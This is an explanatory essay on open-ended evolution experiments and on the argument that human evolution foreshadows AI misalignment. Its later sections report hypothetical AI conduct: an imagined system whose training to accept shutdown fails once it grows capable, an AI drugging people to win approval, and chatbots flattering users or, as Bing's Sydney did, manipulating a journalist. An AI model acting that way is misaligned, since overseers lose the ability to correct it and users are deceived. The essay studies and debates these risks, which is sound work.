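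Biologists can rerun evolution on a small scale with bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain, and has kept them in flasks of sugar solution that also contains citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 15 years and 31,500 generations, bacteria in one population began to do so, and their descendants took over the flask. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that the other eleven populations still had not evolved this ability after 30 years, or roughly 70,000 generations. When Lenski's group restarted evolution from samples frozen during the experiment, citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations had apparently made it more likely. Leon and colleagues conclude that a lineage also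 had to keep its potential to adapt until competition in the flask had subsided.

Other biologists stress how often evolution repeats itself. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, Simon Conway Morris points out that the two main groups of microbes, bacteria and archaea, independently evolved rotary motors for swimming and ways to live in very salty or very hot water. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both repetition and contingency in the same starved bacteria. It distinguishes two kinds of contingent event, those that are unlikely and those that depend on an earlier event but may be quite likely once it has happened.

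The selection effect that distorts the evidence from human intelligence does not distort the citrate result, because nobody's existence depended on it. If each run had a one-in-twelve chance of success, a programmer who did twelve runs would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. But a path with ten such steps in a row, and only one try at each, would succeed about once in 62 billion attempts. Nobody knows how many steps of this kind lie between a simple replicator and a human.

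### Tierra, Avida and Geb

In the 1990s several researchers built worlds in which programs copied themselves and competed, hoping to produce sustained evolution. The ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself into free memory. Random errors altered the copies, and the system deleted old and faulty programs when memory filled up. Parasites soon evolved that were 45 instructions long and had lost the code for copying, so they ran their neighbours' copying code. Some hosts became resistant, and others evolved code that made parasites copy the host. Ray had not planned the parasites or these defences. But short programs copy faster, so selection also favoured shrinking, and one self-sufficient program shrank to 22 instructions. New adaptations then became less frequent, and Tierra never produced anything like the variety of animals and plants.

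Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began in 1993, gives programs extra processing time for performing logical operations on numbers. In 2003 Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami used it to study how complex abilities evolve. They rewarded nine operations. The hardest, checking whether two numbers match bit by bit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of 50 when it was the only operation rewarded. No particular easier operation was essential, but the programs needed some easier operations to build on. This supports Stanley and Lehman's account of deceptive objectives, but it also shows how much the designers contributed by writing the list of rewards. Once a population could perform every operation on the list, it had little left to gain except speed.

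Alastair Channon's Geb, from the late 1990s, has no such list. Its inhabitants move around a grid, controlled by small neural networks that develop from inherited strings of bits. An inhabitant can reproduce with or kill another that it faces, and only these actions determine which inhabitants leave descendants.

In the early 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a way to measure innovation, which researchers needed in order to compare worlds like these with nature. Researchers choose a kind of component, such as a gene or a species, and give each one a counter that goes up for as long as it survives. A useless gene can last a while by luck, so they also run a "shadow" version of the world in which parents are chosen at random. If genes in the shadow rarely last more than 100 time steps, a gene that has lasted 300 in the real run is probably useful. A world passes the test if new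 components keep crossing the threshold and the sum of the counters keeps growing.

In 1997 Bedau, Packard and two colleagues compared the fossil record with two artificial worlds. Activity kept rising in the fossils but not in the software. In 2001 Channon reported that Geb was the first artificial world to pass this test. But Geb has not produced anything that most people would compare with the history of life. In 2019 Channon found that the complexity of Geb's most complex inhabitants keeps increasing as the world and the networks get larger, but only logarithmically. At that rate, going from a thousand inhabitants to a million adds only as much complexity as going from one to a thousand, so more computing power alone would bring very slow progress.

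López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) object in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* that the test requires researchers to decide in advance, and rather arbitrarily, what counts as a component. The test also misses new uses of old components. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, and a count of feathers would not register the change.

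Researchers give two related explanations for why innovation slowed. Clune attributes it to fixed environments: programs in these worlds could adapt to one another, but the rules and landscape stayed as the programmers had made them. For the same reason, an agent that only practices virtual football will never learn to write poetry. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a newer artificial world, attributes the slowdown to grids of simple cells or machine instructions, which give later generations little to build on. Neither explanation has been decisively tested, and small populations and short runs may also be responsible.

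### Whether life on Earth meets the formal definition

The activity test requires choosing which components to track, and the formal definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues requires choosing an observer. Under that definition, the system must keep producing things that are harder for the observer to predict, and seeing more of its past output must always improve the observer's predictions.

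The history of life is both novel and learnable to an observer who studies it in order. It is novel because someone who had seen only bacteria would make a poor guess at a fish and a worse one at a bat. It is learnable because studying fish skeletons would improve the guess at the bat, whose wing bones derive from those in a fish's fin. Hughes and colleagues have not tested this by measuring any observer's errors.

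Taken literally, both conditions are too strict for the fossil record. The novelty condition requires novelty to continue forever, but the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define a finite version, in which a system is open-ended up to some time horizon. Life's horizon is already billions of years, compared with about a month for AdA. López-Díaz and colleagues similarly call evolution "effectively open-ended". The learnability condition requires every additional fossil to improve the observer's predictions. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version, in which more evidence only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse. With these two changes, life on Earth very plausibly qualifies as open-ended.

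A search can have an exact objective and still meet the definition. Hughes and colleagues also count AlphaGo, which DeepMind trained to win at the board game Go, because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text does not qualify, because an observer who had learned the patterns in that text would eventually find nothing new in the model's output.

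Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can produce novel, learnable things forever without getting any better at anything. They propose a definition based on reward. An agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts about its environment, θ. The *bit-equivalent* of a level of reward ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to earn that much on average:

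B(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how much the choice of action depends on the facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose time-averaged bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

Most textbook problems fail. With eight slot machines, a player needs at most three bits of information to pick the best one, and then has nothing useful left to learn. An endless row of slot machines also fails if their payouts are unrelated, because the bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

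Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that passes, which amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward when it is on. The amounts average −1, with a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the switches are worth turning on. The agent can turn on any finite number at once and sees only the noisy total. An agent that learned the exact value of every switch it tested, and left on only the good ones, would gain an average of about 0.08 per switch tested and never run out of switches to test. A standard learning method fails because it tries to turn on infinitely many switches, but Zhu and Van Roy prove that a modified version succeeds.

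The agent with the switches pursues a single unchanging objective and can still improve forever, because its environment never runs out of useful things to learn. This agrees with Clune's diagnosis of the early artificial worlds and suggests that a rich environment may matter more for open-ended search than the absence of a goal. The definition does not apply directly to life, which has no fixed reward like the agent's.

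### Artificial worlds with language models

*TerraLingua* tests whether language can supply the richness that the early worlds lacked. It starts with 20 language model agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, each running the same 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Agents must find food to stay alive, and they die after 100 time steps at most. An agent with enough energy can reproduce, and its offspring inherit a slightly altered set of personality traits. Agents can also leave written notes, which later agents may read, edit or destroy. The underlying model never changes, so only the traits and the notes can evolve.

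The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps, and ended a run early if everyone died. The table gives averages for six of the eight versions.

| Version | Difference from the standard world | Steps before the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Creative | instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| No motivation | instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
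| Long memory | agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | long memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 |
| Unreadable notes | agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Agents instructed to be creative wrote nearly twice as many notes as those in the standard world, but they neglected food and reproduction and quickly died out. In the standard world, agents built on one another's notes. One chain began with greetings and proposals to cooperate, which agents later developed into a formal scheme for sharing energy. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to trace such chains and score the notes for novelty. The longest chains averaged 175 notes in the standard world and 102 in the world with plentiful food. Most notes scored zero, and only about 0.4% in the standard world scored medium or high.

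*TerraLingua* concludes that its world supports open-ended cultural evolution. The chains of notes are good evidence of accumulation, since they were much shallower when agents could not read earlier notes. The evidence of invention is weaker, because the agents' model had learned from human writing, which is full of manifestos, rotas and schemes for sharing. The agents may have been recalling institutions more than inventing them. The scores also measured novelty only against earlier notes in the same run, so "Hello, I'm alive!" got the maximum score because it came first. Runs of 3,000 steps are too short to show whether novelty would level off, as it did in the older worlds.

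In *TerraLingua* the programmers wrote the rules of reproduction, but in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) the language model itself reproduces. Each organism in the main experiment is a tiny model that has memorised its genome, a text that is also a computer program. Running the program trains a new model on the same text. The new model then outputs the text from memory, and any mistakes become mutations in the next generation.

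Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier, which reproduced its genome exactly only 5.5% of the time. Every organism had the same amount of computation and could use whatever was left after its own training to produce offspring. After 16 generations, the survivors copied themselves exactly 92% of the time. Two mutations accounted for most of the improvement, one by enlarging the network and the other by speeding up its learning. In an earlier version, Hintze had chosen parents by speed alone. A mutant that barely trained its network took over, and the population died out because the mutant's offspring could not reproduce.

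Hintze also let organisms copy their network weights directly, with small random changes, while selecting for skill at a simple block-catching game. Across 400 populations, with up to 5,000 generations each, average accuracy rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. Many populations died out as harmful mutations built up. In 12 populations, the organisms disabled the line of code that caused mutations, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. Biological organisms cannot copy themselves perfectly, so selection cannot switch off their mutations in this way. The result suggests that a digital world may need some outside source of variation to keep evolving.

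These organisms were very small, with at most about a million parameters. To see whether a realistic model could reproduce, Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest current language models, train a copy of itself from scratch on text it had generated. After two days on a rented data-centre chip, the copy could reproduce the genome almost perfectly, but its advantage over guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Hintze estimates that making 100 better copies, each with about two thirds of the parent's knowledge, would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card, so evolving a population of capable models this way is not yet practical.

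### Clune's forecast and the models of 2026

In 2019 Clune thought it more likely than not that an AI-generating algorithm would produce general AI before the manual path did, but stressed that the prediction was very uncertain. The main reason was that simple methods that can use ever more computation tend to do best in the long run. Clune expected the manual path to produce the more useful systems in the near and middle term. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette went further in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022), arguing that models trained on fixed datasets would always have blind spots and that only open-ended exploration leads to increasingly general intelligence.

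Developers designed the networks behind the strongest models of 2026 rather than rerunning evolution from simple beginnings. Most of these networks are variants of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers first trained the networks by gradient descent to predict huge amounts of text, much of it written by people. Even the small Qwen3-0.6B learned from about 36 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Developers then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

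This history does not exactly fit either of Clune's paths. Researchers never had to combine dozens of separately invented modules, and a fairly simple method that could use enormous amounts of computation succeeded, as Clune had expected. Some of the training also resembles the third pillar, because developers increasingly generate practice tasks automatically. But the networks learned mainly from a record of human thought, which biological and cultural evolution had already produced, and their training optimized fixed scores throughout. A model trained only on fixed text is not open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' definition, yet such training produced much of what these systems can do.

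None of this refutes the existence proof, which never implied that other routes would fail. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about all evolutionary arguments. The history of life shows that evolutionary search can produce intelligence, not that it is the only or easiest way to do so. Hans Moravec, a roboticist they quote, compared evolved minds to birds, which proved that heavy things could fly long before people built aeroplanes. The aeroplanes that eventually flew used propellers and fixed wings rather than flapping wings.

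## Humans as minds that do not pursue fitness

The history that Clune cites as proof that evolution can produce intelligence is also the main example in the argument for misalignment. Natural selection favoured fitness throughout that history, yet the intelligent species it produced uses contraception and drinks diet soda. Alignment writers often run three claims together when they discuss this:

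- The claim about motives: humans do not consciously aim at fitness.
- The claim about behaviour: what humans do now falls well short of what would maximise their fitness.
- The claim about AI: a mind that valued human welfare only as much as humans value fitness would be a disaster for humanity.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A couple who have twelve children because they love babies may never think about genes, so people can behave much as a fitness maximiser would without wanting to maximise fitness. And even if human behaviour falls far short of maximal fitness, an AI with a similarly partial concern for people might still treat them well.

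### Organisms as executors of adaptations

The claim about motives comes from evolutionary psychology and began as a dispute among researchers who studied animals and people. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) criticised researchers who assumed that organisms evolved to maximise inclusive fitness and should therefore behave adaptively in whatever circumstances they now face. On that assumption, a researcher explains a behaviour by showing that organisms that engage in it leave more descendants today.

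Tooby and Cosmides objected to the idea that animals pursue fitness. Selection has no foresight, they argued, so an animal inherits mechanisms that worked for its ancestors, and these still help it reproduce only if its surroundings resemble the ancestral ones in the relevant ways. They blamed the mistake partly on biologists' loose talk of the "goal" of evolution, which makes it easy to assume that animals share this goal. Some mental mechanisms do seek goals, such as getting food, but the process that built a mechanism is separate from the mechanism itself. They also thought that conscious planning does not free people from the past, because a planner has to sort each new situation into some familiar kind, and ancestral conditions shaped how people do this.

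Symons (1990) made a similar case in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, arguing that the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone to reproduce now. A more striking example is smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk home the same day for a supply that lasted 12 hours. Heavy smokers passed up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to find wives. Smoking very probably reduced the smokers' fitness, though the study behind these figures did not count their children.

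The Efe smokers are a puzzle for a theory on which people pursue fitness. They were not a puzzle for Symons, because ancestral humans had no tobacco and selection had no chance to shape their response to it. A couple of new plants were enough to pull the Efe's behaviour away from their reproductive interests, even though they still lived as hunter-gatherers.

### Why selection produced proxy drives

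Yudkowsky brought these ideas to people interested in AI in two essays of November 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from a sentence by Tooby and Cosmides and compares a taste bud to a screwdriver. A screwdriver's designer intends it to turn screws, but the tool itself does not contain that intention, so it will not reshape itself to fit a different screw. Likewise, a taste for sugar contains no record of why ancestors who had it left more children.

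*Thou Art Godshatter*, published two days later, added an explanation of why humans ended up this way. Yudkowsky imagines an animal whose only goal is to spread its genes. It would not need hunger, because it would know that it must eat in order to reproduce, and it would give up sweets as soon as they became harmful. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle, but that selection was very unlikely to build it. The explanation runs as follows:

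1. Brains learned from rewards for hundreds of millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences.
2. The path from an action to its effect on fitness is long. Eating sugary fruit in autumn builds up fat, the fat helps an animal survive the winter, and the survivor mates in spring. No early brain could work this out.
3. Selection therefore favoured genes that attached rewards to nearby events that tended to go along with fitness, such as a sweet taste, sex or the company of one's young. These rewards are proxy drives.
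4. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. This took a much smaller change to the brain than replacing every drive with a single goal of spreading genes.
5. Planning eventually produced technology that delivers the reward without the effect on fitness.
6. Selection changes a population over many generations, whereas technology can change within one.

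Natural selection is much slower than technological change. Regulators in the United States approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, less than three generations ago. Suppose 1% of people carry a gene that makes them want more children and gives them a one-third advantage over everyone else, the same advantage that dark wings gave the moths in Sotala's example. By the same arithmetic, the gene would take 16 generations, or about 400 years, to reach half the population. Real genes that affect family size have much smaller effects.

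Humans also could not have pursued inclusive fitness as such before Hamilton's work of 1964, though people did want many descendants. Yudkowsky's account is a reconstruction, not an experiment, but it is hard to dispute that drives such as hunger and lust came before long-range planning, since many animals have these drives and show no sign of such planning. The account's relevance to AI depends on whether training also installs crude drives before a system can understand what its designers want.

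### Sweeteners, contraception and sperm banks

The usual examples differ from one another. The first is the taste for sweetness. In the ancestral environment, calories were scarce and sweet food was nearly always ripe fruit or honey. A scoop of ice cream combines more sugar, fat and salt than any food ancestral humans could find, so it triggers the old reward more strongly than the foods that shaped it. Ice cream still provides calories, but sucralose, an artificial sweetener, provides essentially none. It tastes far sweeter than sugar, so it triggers the reward without the benefit that once came with it.

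Sucralose is good evidence for the claim about motives, because it shows that people like the taste itself. But it hardly supports the claim about behaviour, because where food is plentiful, someone who replaces sugar with sucralose may be healthier for it and no less likely to have children.

Contraception affects fitness directly. Suppose a couple have sex 100 times in a year, with a 3% chance of conception each time. The chance of at least one conception is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A contraceptive that makes conception a hundred times less likely each time reduces the yearly chance to about 3%. The couple's desire for sex is as strong as before, but it now rarely leads to a child.

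Econlib (2010) quotes the standard explanation from the science writer Robert Wright, which is that selection made people love sex and then love the babies that followed, so it did not have to make them want babies in advance. This explains why people have sex without trying to conceive, but not why they want small families, since a couple with contraceptives can stop using them. Econlib also describes the economist Robin Hanson's more sociological explanation, that energetic young people try to gain status by "saving the world". Status probably helped ancestral humans to reproduce as well, so on this account one proxy drive has displaced another. Contraceptive technology cannot be the whole cause, because birth rates in France began to fall in the eighteenth century, long before the pill.

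Unlike contraception, which allows sex without fitness, a sperm bank lets a man increase his fitness without sex, love or a family to raise. *Ethical sperm donation* cites reports from around 2013 that an average donor at Cryos, the largest Danish sperm bank, could assume that he had fathered 25 children. One donor on an American registry had more than 200 children. With modest effort, a man with two children at home could father 25 more by donating.

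Sperm banks pay their donors, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. If men wanted to spread their genes, they would queue to donate and pay for the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people compete much harder for promotions and places at famous universities. Limited demand for sperm cannot explain the payments, because competition among eager donors would drive the price to zero. Of the three examples, this is the clearest evidence about motives, since donation offers men fitness without the usual proxies, and most are not interested.

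### How far births have fallen

In 2024, the United Nations estimated world fertility at about 2.25 births per woman, down from nearly five in 1950. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady without migration. In the most industrialised regions, the average fell from between three and four births to two or fewer, according to a chart that accompanies *A lot of people want kids*. South Korea recorded 0.75 in 2024, while the average in sub-Saharan Africa was still above four.

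How strongly these figures count against the claim about behaviour depends on what they are compared with. The human population barely grew for most of its history, so the average woman must have had only slightly more than two children who survived to adulthood, though she gave birth to more. A modern woman who has two children will probably see both grow up. By this measure, people in much of the world leave about as many surviving offspring as their ancestors did, and only countries such as South Korea have fallen far below that level.

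People today have fewer children than they could. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America that avoided contraception, averaged about ten children per married woman in the mid-twentieth century. Most families in rich countries could feed more than two children but choose not to have that many.

Among Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, having few children reduced long-term fitness. In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson used records of about 14,000 of them and all their descendants to test whether parents who concentrate on two children end up with more grandchildren. The descendants of people with small families did better at school and earned more, but there were fewer of them.

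### From human drives to AI

None of this evidence is about machines. Hubinger and colleagues connected it to them in 2019 by introducing general terms for a base optimizer that produces a mesa-optimizer. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an everyday example. People inherit hunger rather than an instinct to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese, so they have to work out those steps themselves.

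Hubinger and colleagues generalized from humans to a hypothesis about any search that produces another searcher, whether the first search adjusts genes or the weights of a neural network. Researchers have to study a particular AI system to find out whether it searches for ways to reach goals of its own.

Soares's 2022 essay on humans and fitness tests the claim about motives by asking what people would give up, rather than what they say they want. Suppose someone offered to remove your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and replace it with a mechanical module that served your fitness better. Or suppose you could die now, and something made from your atoms would then spread your genes as effectively as possible. A creature that cared only about fitness would accept both offers. Most people would find the second abhorrent. This is a reply to the suspicion that people pursue fitness unconsciously,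 but it relies on readers' reactions rather than observed choices.

Two goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary cases and different actions in extreme ones. A farmer in 1700 who wanted children would have acted much like one who wanted to spread his genes, but the two goals diverge once people can have children without passing on their genes. By the same argument, an AI that cared about something close to human welfare might behave well while its options were limited, and later find ways to satisfy its actual goal that no human would choose. Soares expects this divergence to grow as the AI becomes more powerful.

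Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) puts more weight on unpredictability. According to AI Frontiers, the book argues that nobody who knew only the rules of natural selection could have foreseen sucralose or the peacock's tail, and that engineers who train an AI to earn human approval likewise cannot foresee what it will want. It might drug people so that they express happiness, or develop a preference as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the online supplement, says that human extinction would be a side effect of such an AI's pursuit of something else and would not require it to resent anyone.

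The peacock's tail is a poor example of a departure from fitness. A large tail makes a peacock easier to catch, but peahens prefer it, so it spread because it increased the number of offspring. It shows only how hard it is to predict what selection will produce. More importantly, the disaster does not follow from the facts about humans alone. The AI's concern for people would also have to be as loosely connected to their welfare as human drives are to fitness, and the AI would have to gain enough power to act on the difference before anyone could correct it.

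### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell drew the opposite lesson from human evolution in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Cannell was responding to Soares's forecast of a "sharp left turn", in which the abilities of AI systems suddenly outgrow whatever kept their behaviour in line. Cannell argues that if human intelligence had escaped evolution's control in this way, the human population should have collapsed. Instead there are more than eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell gives humans a score of more than 10,000, compared with 1 for a typical great ape species.

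Cannell largely accepts the claim about motives but thinks it misses the point, because he judges selection by how well the species reproduced. In his view, a mixture of drives kept the species reproducing without giving each person an explicit wish to spread genes, even though many individuals have no children. His objection is therefore to the claims about behaviour and AI.

Cannell also says that some people come close to pursuing fitness deliberately, and mentions the old nobility's obsession with bloodlines. The essay *Deprecated* once defended the similar view that some humans are fitness maximisers, but after readers replied, its author decided that the claim relied on too loose a sense of "optimizer" and withdrew it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a handful of people may really care about their genes. They are a little sceptical, and suggest that some people who try to pass on their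 genes as much as possible may really want to beat the competition. The nobles cared about heirs who carried the family name, which is close to fitness but not the same.

Commenters on Cannell's essay replied that a headcount measures the wrong quantity. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and this can happen while the population shrinks. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 5% more offspring than their neighbours, but the gene's spread also harms the whole group, eventually cutting the offspring of carriers and non-carriers alike by 20%. The gene still spreads every generation because carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers. Once everyone carries it, each person leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before, so a previously steady population shrinks by 16% per generation.

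Another commenter objected that relative frequency is then a strange measure of success, because a gene that spread to everyone while reducing a population from a million to ten would count as completely successful. Cannell adds that selection between groups and species works against such genes. The critics reply that selection within populations is much stronger. They also object to declaring, after seeing an extreme result, that the search had been optimizing for it.

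The critics have the better case on the biology. Fitness is relative by definition, and a person who turns down chances to have children has lower fitness than one who takes them, however large the species grows. The claim that humans do not pursue fitness therefore still holds. Cannell's point is a stronger objection to the claim about AI, because an AI's designers would care much more about how well people actually lived than about whether the AI had served them as well as it possibly could. Most people would be delighted if AI increased human welfare as much as human intelligence increased the number of copies of human genes.

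But Cannell's evidence that this outcome is likely comes from a single species. Cannell notes that archaeologists have found no ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or seafaring whales that lost interest in breeding and died out. That would be reassuring if many species had developed civilisations and kept reproducing, but as far as anyone knows, only humans have developed one, and their birth rate is falling. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Cannell would reply that predictions of a future collapse are not evidence, which is fair to a point, but births have already fallen.

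### People who still want children

A milder objection is that human drives have persisted fairly well in surroundings very different from those in which they evolved. Most people still want to eat, stay alive, find partners and raise children. If AI systems kept as much concern for humans as humans have kept for survival and family, the result might be tolerable. This objection does not affect the claim about motives, but it weakens the claim about behaviour and directly challenges the claim about AI.

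In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people want children, which is not the same as wanting to pass on DNA. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery, making the child immune to disease without changing its personality. They expect that parents would hesitate at first, but that nearly everyone would accept the treatment once it was cheap and reliable, even though accepting it would be a total failure by the standard of genetic fitness.

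No such treatment exists, so the example shows only what the two of them expect parents to do. Their guess is plausible, since adoptive parents readily love children who carry none of their genes. But the example may prove less about AI than they suggest. The children in it are healthy, their parents are happy, and the only thing lost is a molecule that nobody involved cares about. The comparison predicts a disaster only if an AI would treat human lives as these parents treat DNA, as something it can replace without losing what it really values. If the AI valued the people themselves, its attitude would be closer to the parents' love for their children than to their indifference to genes.

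Some drives have also kept their connection to fitness better than others. Almost all children in rich countries reach adulthood, so the wish to stay alive still helps people survive long enough to reproduce. Part of the reason may be that technology can separate sex from pregnancy but cannot satisfy the wish to stay alive unless people actually stay alive. An AI's concern for people would therefore be safer if only their actual welfare could satisfy it. If human approval could satisfy it, the concern would be more like the sex drive, because an AI might find ways to get approval without helping anyone.

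Selection may eventually bring human desires closer to fitness. People who strongly want children will have more of them, and if the desire is partly heritable, it will spread. Some of Cannell's readers expect this and point to religious communities with large families. Others answer that culture changes much faster than genes, so the children of those communities may adopt the habits of the people around them. Neither outcome would help the people who lived while desires and fitness diverged, and that period is the part of the comparison that worries alignment writers.

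### Hanson's reply to the book

Robin Hanson reviewed the 2025 book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. As he paraphrases it, the book argues that a mind's past selection or training reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances, so nobody can predict what powerful AIs will want, and most of the things they could want would lead them to kill everyone. Hanson objects that this argument proves too much, because it also applies to human descendants, whose values will change unpredictably through culture and selection. By the same reasoning, people today should expect their descendants to be joyless and murderous, and should prevent any large change in human values.

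Hanson objects to the inference from human motives and behaviour to AI, but does not dispute the claims about humans, such as that people like sucralose or use contraception. Hanson also anticipates two replies. The first is that AI values might change faster than human ones. Hanson answers that culture changes human values quickly too, and that the amount of experience a mind goes through matters more than elapsed time. The second is that human desires are harder to reshape, and Hanson answers that culture already reshapes them a great deal.

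A commenter replied that most ways of putting iron together do not make a good engine, but that this does not mean every change to an engine ruins it. Engineers who understand the design can improve it, whereas random changes to the blueprint will break it. Similarly, people who value joy can deliberately raise children, or build minds, that value it too, and the danger lies in leaving the result to chance. This partly supports Hanson's conclusion, because it implies that unguided changes in human values would also be dangerous. But it is also a reason to worry more about AI, since human children inherit a brain much like their parents' and grow up among people who try to pass on their values.

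Hanson has a stronger case when he doubts that past selection tells us nothing. Evolutionary psychology, the source of the argument, assumes that it tells us something. Symons thought that the sugar, salt and fat in fast food might reveal more about human appetites than the diet of hunter-gatherers does, because modern cooks are free to give people what they evolved to like. Someone who knew the conditions of ancestral life could have predicted that people would seek out foods sweeter than fruit, and sex without pregnancy, but not the chemical formula of sucralose. Someone who knew the conditions of an AI's training might likewise predict the general direction of its drives and get the details wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the details are what kill people. That may be true, but it is a narrower claim than saying that the whole outcome is unpredictable.

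### Collier on minds trained on human text

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the same book, Clara Collier asks whether the AI systems that companies actually build are likely to have alien goals. She does not discuss evolution, so she does not dispute the claims about motives and behaviour. The book says that engineers grow these systems instead of designing them, and treats this as a reason to expect strange values. Collier points out that Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI by hand. If both methods lead to alien values, the fact that modern systems are grown cannot add much support to the argument.

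Collier adds that growing an AI may even help, because today's most capable systems learn from human-written text, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. The harmful behaviour seen so far has had familiar motives. Chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps people talking, which makes money for the company. Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up a journalist's marriage, but it sounded more like a jealous ex-girlfriend than an alien, and later systems very rarely behave like that.

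This weakens one part of the comparison with evolution. In Yudkowsky's 2007 account, selection produced proxy drives partly because no early brain could represent fitness. A language model has read many descriptions of what people value before its developers train it to be helpful, so they can reward behaviour that draws on those descriptions. But a model could understand human values without caring about them, just as biologists have understood inclusive fitness since the 1960s without trying to maximise their own. Collier also doubts that the methods that corrected Sydney's behaviour will be enough for much more capable and independent systems, but expects AI to improve gradually enough for researchers to learn from its failures. Collier thinks the book's certainty of disaster depends on a sudden jump in ability that it barely defends. Yudkowsky, replying to an earlier version of the review,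 denied that his arguments depend on one.

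## The sudden growth of human culture as a forecast for AI

Collier's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is partly about whether AI will improve gradually or in a jump. Three years before their book, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) used human evolution to argue for a jump. Human ancestors spent millions of years making little more than stone tools. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, their descendants developed farming, science and spacecraft. Soares expects AI systems to go through a similar change, a "sharp left turn", and expects developers to lose control of the systems' goals when it happens.

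### The sharp left turn

The argument has four steps:

1. Selection shaped human brains for life on the savannah, but the same brains could also do physics. Nature did not have to kill off generations of bad rocket engineers before people could reach the Moon.
2. Human motives did not come to track fitness in the same way. Once people could reason about fitness, they invented condoms.
3. The cause is general. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training on almost any of them pushes a mind towards general competence. Nothing pushes its goals towards its designers' goals with similar force.
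4. An AI that becomes generally competent will therefore be able to do far more than its training covered, while the good behaviour that its developers saw in training breaks down.

Yudkowsky supports step 3 by arguing that training can correct false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions. But a wrong goal produces no error to correct if it earns the right score in every test, as with the agent that chased red things in a maze full of red doors.

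Soares illustrates such an event with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its engineers train an AI in video games and simulations to follow instructions in English, to let operators remove it from a game, and to avoid stripping a landscape of resources. The training works, and they conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes able to master fields such as bioengineering and psychology. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal, but its training to accept shutdown fails, because being shut down would interfere with almost any goal.

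A sharp left turn requires both a sudden gain in general ability and a failure of alignment methods that used to work. It could happen without an AI redesigning itself, since humans overtook other animals without being able to rewire their own brains.

### Pope on learning that dies with the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, agrees that human abilities grew suddenly but attributes this to a peculiarity of biological evolution. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Its offspring inherit only genes, which selection changes slightly in each generation. Humans began to pass on some of their learning through culture, so each generation could start from what the last one knew.

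Pope estimates how much difference this made:

- Suppose a brain adjusts itself twice a second, which Pope considers conservative. A generation of 20 years lasts about 630 million seconds, so one person goes through roughly 1.2 billion learning steps.
- Selection takes one step in the same period.
- If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still keeps the equivalent of about 120,000 steps per generation. Pope rounds this to culture advancing about 100,000 times faster than genes.

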